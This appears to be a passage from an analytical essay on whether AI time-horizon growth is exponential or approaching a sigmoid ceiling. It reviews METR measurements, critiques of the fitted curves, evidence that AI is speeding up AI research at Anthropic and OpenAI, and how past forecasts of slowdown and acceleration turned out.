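Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason growth had looked exponential for so long. In their model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and a factor for its reasoning ability. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

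This is a multiplicative version of the stacked sigmoids that describe successive aircraft engines. Multiplication makes sense because a reasoning model is built on a pretrained model, and better reasoning improves a good base model more than a poor one.

They proved a theorem about a simplified case, in which several technologies multiply together, have the same growth rate and reach their inflection points at regular intervals. For example, three technologies that would each double capability every year together multiply it by eight per year. Growth drops to about fourfold a year once one technology has flattened, then to twofold once a second has, and it fades out after the last inflection point. By that inflection point, capability has reached at least a quarter of its final value.

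In this simplified case growth can only slow down, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figures, where growth rose from about threefold to about tenfold a year. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up, because its factor for reasoning applies only to reasoning models. But it plateaus because it assumes that there are two technologies and that no third will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough of the same size is likely.

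The fit does little to support the choice of sigmoids for the two factors. It had an error of 203.69, which rose to 2,874.67 when Ge and colleagues replaced the two sigmoids with exponentials. The version with exponentials did so much worse because they fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks but measured its error on the models' horizons. It can match METR's curve almost perfectly if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of only 339.93.

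Ge and colleagues aimed only "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", and wrote that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They are right that these forecasts are fragile, since the derivation above shows that a record like METR's is compatible with a wide range of ceilings. For the same reason, their inflection dates deserve much less confidence.

### What happened after the fit

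A model had already exceeded the single sigmoid's ceiling by the time the paper appeared. A sigmoid that passes near o3's 110 minutes seven weeks before its inflection point levels off at roughly four hours. Cotra reports that by mid-January 2026 METR's longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

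The two-technology model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend somewhat longer, until about July 2026, when that trend, counted from o3, would have reached eight hours. After 6 June 2026, neither of the model's two factors could more than double, so the horizon could at most quadruple, to around 32 hours. The model's actual limit was lower, because base ability was already well past its inflection point.

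METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It reported tests of publicly available models, focusing on skills that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

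A working week is about 40 hours, above even the generous limit of 32. The seven-month trend, counted from o3, would have reached 13 hours by the day of the update, about a third of that. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the change would have to have caused a large error for this record to be consistent with a slowdown.

Horizons have overtaken earlier sigmoid fits but could still follow a sigmoid with a higher ceiling. If the horizon is now 40 hours and the underlying exponential doubles every 3.6 months, the inflection point would be about 16 months away with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, but only two months away with a ceiling of 100 hours. With the 100-hour ceiling, horizons would already be taking six months to double, so measuring a few more models on sufficiently long tasks should be enough to distinguish the two. Distinguishing a ceiling of 1,000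 hours from one of 10,000 would take much longer.

Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion by reanalyzing METR's data with Bayesian methods, which estimate how probable different values of each unknown are instead of choosing a single best fit. Four differently shaped curves fitted the existing results about equally well and differed only in their predictions for later dates. Choosing between them therefore requires knowledge of the inputs, such as how long developers can keep increasing compute.

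This uncertainty isn't strong evidence for a plateau. If the data can't rule out a ceiling just above the current horizon, they also can't rule out continued exponential growth or an acceleration.

### How much the hours depend on human timings

Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans carry over into the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these errors matter. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it is often estimated from only a handful of successful attempts. The reanalysis accounted for this uncertainty and for failed attempts.

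The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than you would guess from the times of those who succeed. If the timings were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the recent pace.

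ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, it would have underestimated how long the long tasks take a typical professional, while its figures for short tasks would be about right. For example, if a typical professional would need four hours for the tasks METR lists as two hours, there would have been one more doubling between GPT-2 and o3, and the doubling time between them would fall from 193 days to 178. If METR gave the harder tasks to weaker professionals, it would have overstated the growth rate.

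### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, and used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

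Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart. On all 12 measures tried, the new method was better than the old one at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it, mostly because it did better for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new horizons for some of these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

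If an AI's ability improves steadily, its horizon grows more slowly where difficulty rises faster with task length. Suppose that ability rises by one unit a year, and that tasks ten times as long are normally one unit harder. The horizon then grows tenfold a year. If difficulty rose three times as quickly with length for tasks of more than 40 hours, growth beyond that point would drop to about 2.2-fold a year. The chart would show a sharp slowdown even though the AI was improving as fast as before.

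The error could also go the other way. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether tasks longer than those in the current suite will follow the same pattern. If difficulty rises little with length among some of these longer tasks, slowing progress would look like a boom. METR's November update included tasks in this longer range.

They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's original line. The flat stretch is short enough that METR's simpler formula apparently tracked overall ability well, even where it got the hours wrong. This makes the past trend more credible as a record of improvement, although the horizons are harder to take literally as hours.

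An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours does not have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. In their analysis, a system either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A system with a horizon of one working week would therefore complete some week-long tasks nearly every time and fail at others nearly every time. Its horizon can grow because it becomes more reliable or because it learns to do new kinds of work.

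### Tasks that need judgement

The trend line covers work that software can check, but the November update also included tasks that people have to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the tests. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, less well than people did.

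METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a test can meet the bar without being good enough for a researcher to want to use. Both indicate that models are weaker at designing tests than at programming, and the ratings suggest that they are improving.

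The likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answers quickly, whereas it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good. OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees give its models.

Two grades a year apart can't show whether progress on judgement is exponential, linear or close to a ceiling. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on tasks that require judgement to remain hard to establish. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks in 2025, but software scored even the messy ones. If judgement does improve more slowly, the time horizon could keep doubling on checkable work while the length of a whole project that an AI can handle alone grows only as fast as its judgement allows. A researcher who spends nine hours programming and one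 hour choosing what to try would still have to spend that one hour after AI had taken over all the programming.

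## Observations from inside AI companies

AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, which makes a plateau harder to forecast. A field needs more effort as discoveries get harder, and better models can supply some of it. This feedback could delay a slowdown or turn it into an acceleration. The effect could also be small, because faster programming doesn't help researchers who are waiting for computing power or don't know what to try next. Chollet expected such bottlenecks to keep progress linear. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published relevant measurements between September and November 2026.

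### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did as much work as two and a half full-time employees, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

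METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's measurement supports.

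Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. The scale has no maximum, so the scores' position on it does not explain the faster rise, although Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

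METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. But it also found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers described only "signs of life". If both judgements are right, AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people rather than replacing them.

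METR has observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to Lorica, this outlook covers the next year. It is better evidence on whether a sigmoid's slowdown is approaching than a curve fitted from outside, because it comes from people who looked closely for one. But a bottleneck that will matter in 2029 could easily be invisible in 2026.

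Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not have been conclusive.

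Confidence in the conclusion therefore depends on trust in METR. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. It has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The estimate of AI's share remains a judgement by a few people who saw ambiguous data, though none of this suggests that METR invented a speed-up.

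Anthropic's own statements also suggest that AI progress may be accelerating. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

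### Other explanations for the speed-up

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because of a one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had got a year earlier. This explanation doesn't require AI to have sped up AI research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nobody credited coding agents with that because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but their later speed-up was by a similar factor.

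Two facts are consistent with Anthropic catching up. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, some of whom had already sped up during the comparison period. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose about as fast after GPT-5 as before it, so Anthropic sped up while the public frontier did not. Anthropic's unreleased models are harder to explain this way, since Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

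A mixture of causes could also explain the chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted it and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, a larger type of model, does not fit alone but fits well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to tell a jump plus a moderate speed-up from a doubling.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes AI's share. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

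software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If only labour grows, it has to increase about 3.5-fold to double progress, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If research compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough. After allowing for such growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This split matters for the sigmoid question because a speed-up that relies on buying more research compute each year will fade when budgets stop growing, whereas better models could keep supplying labour.

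### How OpenAI's agents do on real research tasks

In its September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI looked at individual tasks instead of overall progress. It examined the jobs its researchers had given to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. An AI classifier judged whether each job had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

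These tasks come from real work, which is a clear advantage over a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate harder ones as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Leaving out uncertain cases could bias the results in either direction. The judge is an AI system too, and it may miss the same faults that the agent missed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives newer figures. It estimates that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the software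 that runs finished models.

Over the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers nevertheless used the agents more and more. The median researcher's use would have cost over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that its compute supply had grown too.

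### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the charts people use to predict very rapid progress. Using horizons at 80% success, he converted the Epoch Capabilities Index score of each company's model into the horizon METR's tests would be expected to show. He then compared this with the horizon implied by the company's internal data. The expected horizon was 33 times as long as the implied one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

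Naam estimates that the best model available on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

METR would not dispute that real work is harder than its tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that software can't score. It also notes that results drop substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole. Naam adds an estimate of how large the difference is.

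He answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion. Judging by the figures given earlier, a poor conversion could account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings of the time horizon, at roughly five index points each, so the index would have to be off by some 25 points to explain the whole gap. That is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

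Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This affects the factors of 133 and 177, because they compare each company's internal results with the best model from any company. It affects the factors of 33 and 41 much less, because they compare each company's model with itself. Anthropic's agents might still do better on real work than their index scores suggest, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

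The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some tasks fail because the request was unclear or a necessary file didn't exist, and no model could have done them. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as is typical in METR's tests, and that 15% of real tasks are impossible whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. By METR's formula, its 80% horizon falls by four-fifths, while its 50% horizon falls by about a third. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

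OpenAI's figures suggest that agents fail at short tasks surprisingly often for systems that can do long ones. If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks of about three hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is about eleven times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's tests. Measured at 50% success, Naam's gap for OpenAI would shrink from 33 to between 12 and 18. That is still large, and the 80% figure may be more useful to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

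### Level of ability and rate of growth

A gap between benchmark and real-world ability does not by itself imply slower progress, because overstating horizons by a constant factor does not change how fast they grow. If real-world horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, and both doubled every 3.6 months (the recent rate in METR's tests), real-world ability would lag behind the benchmark by about 18 months.

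More importantly for this question, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap is widening. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and horizons on real work every 7.2, the ratio between them would double every 7.2 months, and METR's trend would become steadily less informative about research work.

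OpenAI's figures for longer tasks do not show this slower growth. Going from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success, from 0.30 to 0.85. The matching increase in the time horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

| Assumed ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon | Growth in 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5, typical of METR's tests | 3.4-fold | 4.0 months |
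| 11, derived from OpenAI's figures | 6-fold | 2.7 months |

METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months lies between these two values. The calculation uses only two months and one range of task lengths, so it can't establish a trend. Naam also covers a shorter period, and growth may have been faster in the spring than in the summer. Both findings could be correct if agents were getting better at long tasks while the causes of failure on short ones persisted. In that case, reliability is improving slowly while the range of tasks that agents can sometimes do is growing quickly. People who need reliability would then reach a different conclusion about whether AI is slowing down than people who need range.

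### Whether automating tasks speeds up research

Even agents that succeed at most tasks might not make a field advance faster. In the 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about science in general. They observe that scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but progress hasn't sped up to match. If producing papers isn't what holds science back, they argue, helping scientists produce more of them is like adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth.

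Data from AI companies illustrate the difference between output and progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

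Computing power may also limit progress. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. The share of computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if they were short of computing power rather than ideas.

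Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research it has automated shows how much the remaining work can matter. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

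According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the task's level of automation. If Claude overrates its own contribution by a constant amount, the 26% is too high, but the increase since February is still informative. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so it must flatten eventually, whatever happens to the pace of research.

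If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, people would still have 74% of the work to do, and research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would also have to speed up that 74% more than sevenfold. The total gain from automation therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with the work people still lead.

METR's assessment is partial evidence against Narayanan's view as applied to AI, because it measured improvement in the models rather than lines of code or numbers of experiments. If AI caused most of the speed-up, bottlenecks had not cancelled out its contribution by October 2026. Nostalgebraist's and Tadepalli's explanations weaken this evidence, since under each of them AI caused less of the speed-up. The evidence is also limited because the index measures well-specified tasks, so a bottleneck in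 judgement could go undetected for some time.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from it. She first asks how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of that progress and compute growth has not sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase between fourfold and ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. She settles on a roughly tenfold increase in labour,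 as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to the required speed-up but is weaker support than it looks. In its May review, METR judged that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The required speed-up is also well below tenfold if nostalgebraist or Tadepalli is right.

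Cotra then considers what happens if better models speed up research further, which produces still better models. If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) within a year. She does not present this outcome as certain.

Whether it compounds depends on how fast labour grows compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose each step adds the same amount of capability but takes twice as much research effort as the one before. Compute for experiments stays fixed, so effort grows with the square root of labour. The table shows how many months each step takes, depending on how much labour the previous step added.

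| Step | Labour doubles with each step | Labour quadruples | Labour grows ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 34 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 48 | 12 | 2.4 |

When labour grows ninefold, the steps become so short that any number of them would fit into 36 months. No real process can continue like that, but this is the kind of feedback Cotra has in mind. When labour only doubles, progress slows down even though AI keeps making researchers more productive, but it never reaches a ceiling, so even this case is a poor match for a sigmoid.

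Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what can be learned from METR's findings about each part of the same loop. A moderate improvement in models has recently added a great deal of research labour, more than Davidson had expected. The added labour has sped up progress even though compute growth did not accelerate, which counts against the economists who expected a compute shortage to cancel almost all of the benefit. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but still thinks acceleration after that point "could go either way".

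The main reason for this caution is that a bottleneck can take effect later. If labour becomes ten or a hundred times as plentiful while experiments stay as expensive as before, researchers may run out of ways to substitute thinking for testing. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in labour always produces ten times the effort, so the rule leaves out this possibility. Some algorithms may also need large training runs to show their value, and faster thinking can't replace those runs.

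## How past forecasts of slowdown and acceleration turned out

Two series of official projections are the usual warning against calling a sigmoid too early. The International Energy Agency projects how much solar power countries will install in its annual World Energy Outlook. Astral Codex Ten, relying on a chart by A. E. Hoekstra, describes edition after edition projecting that installations would soon level off or even dip, while actual installations kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations made a similar mistake in countries where births were falling steadily, repeatedly projecting that the decline would soon ease when it instead continued.

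Suppose installations grow by 30% a year and a forecaster expects them to stay flat. Actual installations will be 1.3 times the forecast after one year, 3.7 times after five and almost 14 times after ten. But each year's edition starts from the latest figure, so the error resets to zero and the forecaster can easily repeat it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the energy agency, whose main scenarios assume that governments will do only what they have already enacted or announced. Such a projection can be wrong because a government later adds a subsidy, even if the reasoning was sound. The United Nations was right that the decline in birth rates has to end, since they can't fall below zero, but anyone who predicts a levelling-off every year will eventually be right, after many wrong dates. Astral Codex Ten notes that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year, though Colombia's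 and Chile's have not.

The airspeed record shows how a forecast could make the opposite error, by expecting growth to continue after it stops. The record rose by 4.3% a year from 1939 to 1976 and hasn't risen since. Another 50 years at that rate would have brought it to about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. In Astral Codex Ten's view, a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted the halt, but the blog doesn't name anyone who did.

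### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the longest at the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Each of these numbers is close to what a different doubling time would give. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they had over the long run, they would reach 15 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every five months would give 24 hours, and every 3.8 months about 40. Her range therefore ran from the long-run pace to one close to the recent pace, with her median in between.

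By 5 March, Cotra considered the median much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of 19 software tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check this.

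Faisal reports that METR's November figure was about a working week, or 40 hours. If it kept doubling at the recent pace, it would reach about 52 hours by New Year. The January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and the March guess too high by a factor of at least 1.9.

ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human timings could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and neither miss is clearly larger than that. Kinniment and colleagues included the words "getting harder to measure" in the title of the November update. Cotra was right in March that progress was beating her forecast, but it is hard to say by how much.

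She was more clearly wrong about mathematics. She listed five things AI probably wouldn't do in 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. OpenAI's October release, which included results on 372 open problems, showed that this prediction was wrong. But she doesn't always guess low. Her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark, although she expected AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $17 billion and it reached about $30.5 billion.

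In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table shows four of these forecasts, all for the end of 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events.

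| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 32% is striking because Todd's forecasts were higher than most. OpenAI had announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, so he expected a gain of only about eight points in two years. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged gains at low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. It is closer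 to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer.

Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 implied a FrontierMath score of 80–85% at the end of the year, which was far closer to the actual results than Todd's forecast from August 2025. She had seen five more months of results, and she derived the figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of guessing the percentage directly.

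The largest miss in Todd's collection comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and it helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

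Heads of AI companies were the most accurate forecasters in his comparison, though slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Forecasts that were too fast

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. He considered this plausible, but it was not his central forecast, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). When GPT-5 came out in August, METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

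Greenblatt then cut his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate gives about 15 hours by the date of METR's November 2026 update. METR reported about 40 hours, so his revised forecast underestimated the growth.

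In spring 2026 he raised his estimate back up to a little under 30% for essentially the same date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains his main error. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he had expected horizons about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. An AI can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting itself until the program passes. He still found models poor at judgement, which he thought was improving much more slowly.

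*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fast forecast, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed nine months after publication would happen about 14 months after publication.

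One of the scenario's clearest misses was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

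The 65% figure depends on choices made in grading the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they published, which contained an error.

The scenario was also more likely than not to run ahead of events, by its authors' own estimates. They had called 2027 the single most likely year for AI of this kind, but their median estimates were later.

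The gap then narrowed. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That conclusion relies on METR's estimate of AI's share, which nostalgebraist and Tadepalli dispute.

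Anthropic's revenue is a simple example of an exponential trend extrapolated too far. In July, Wiblin noted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the company's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May and was growing at a rate of 85-fold a year. At that rate, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028. Wiblin presented this as a naive extrapolation, and it failed within months. Revenue would have had to reach about $207 billion in September to stay on the trend, but Todd puts it at around $65 billion. Growth from May to September was still fast, at about 2.6-fold a year.

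### The plateau claims after GPT-5

Many people took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled. Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the model "a small step for intelligence", and Wiblin said the public considered it a flop. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy described AI agents as "slop" that would need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he described an earthquake in the programming profession.

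GPT-5 was on trend. It scored almost 24 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-4 had 29 months earlier, but people compared it with o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before. At 14 points a year, scores rise by fewer than five points in four months. When companies release models more often, the improvement from one model to the next gets smaller even if the pace of progress is unchanged, so a disappointing release is weak evidence of a plateau unless one also considers the time since the previous release.

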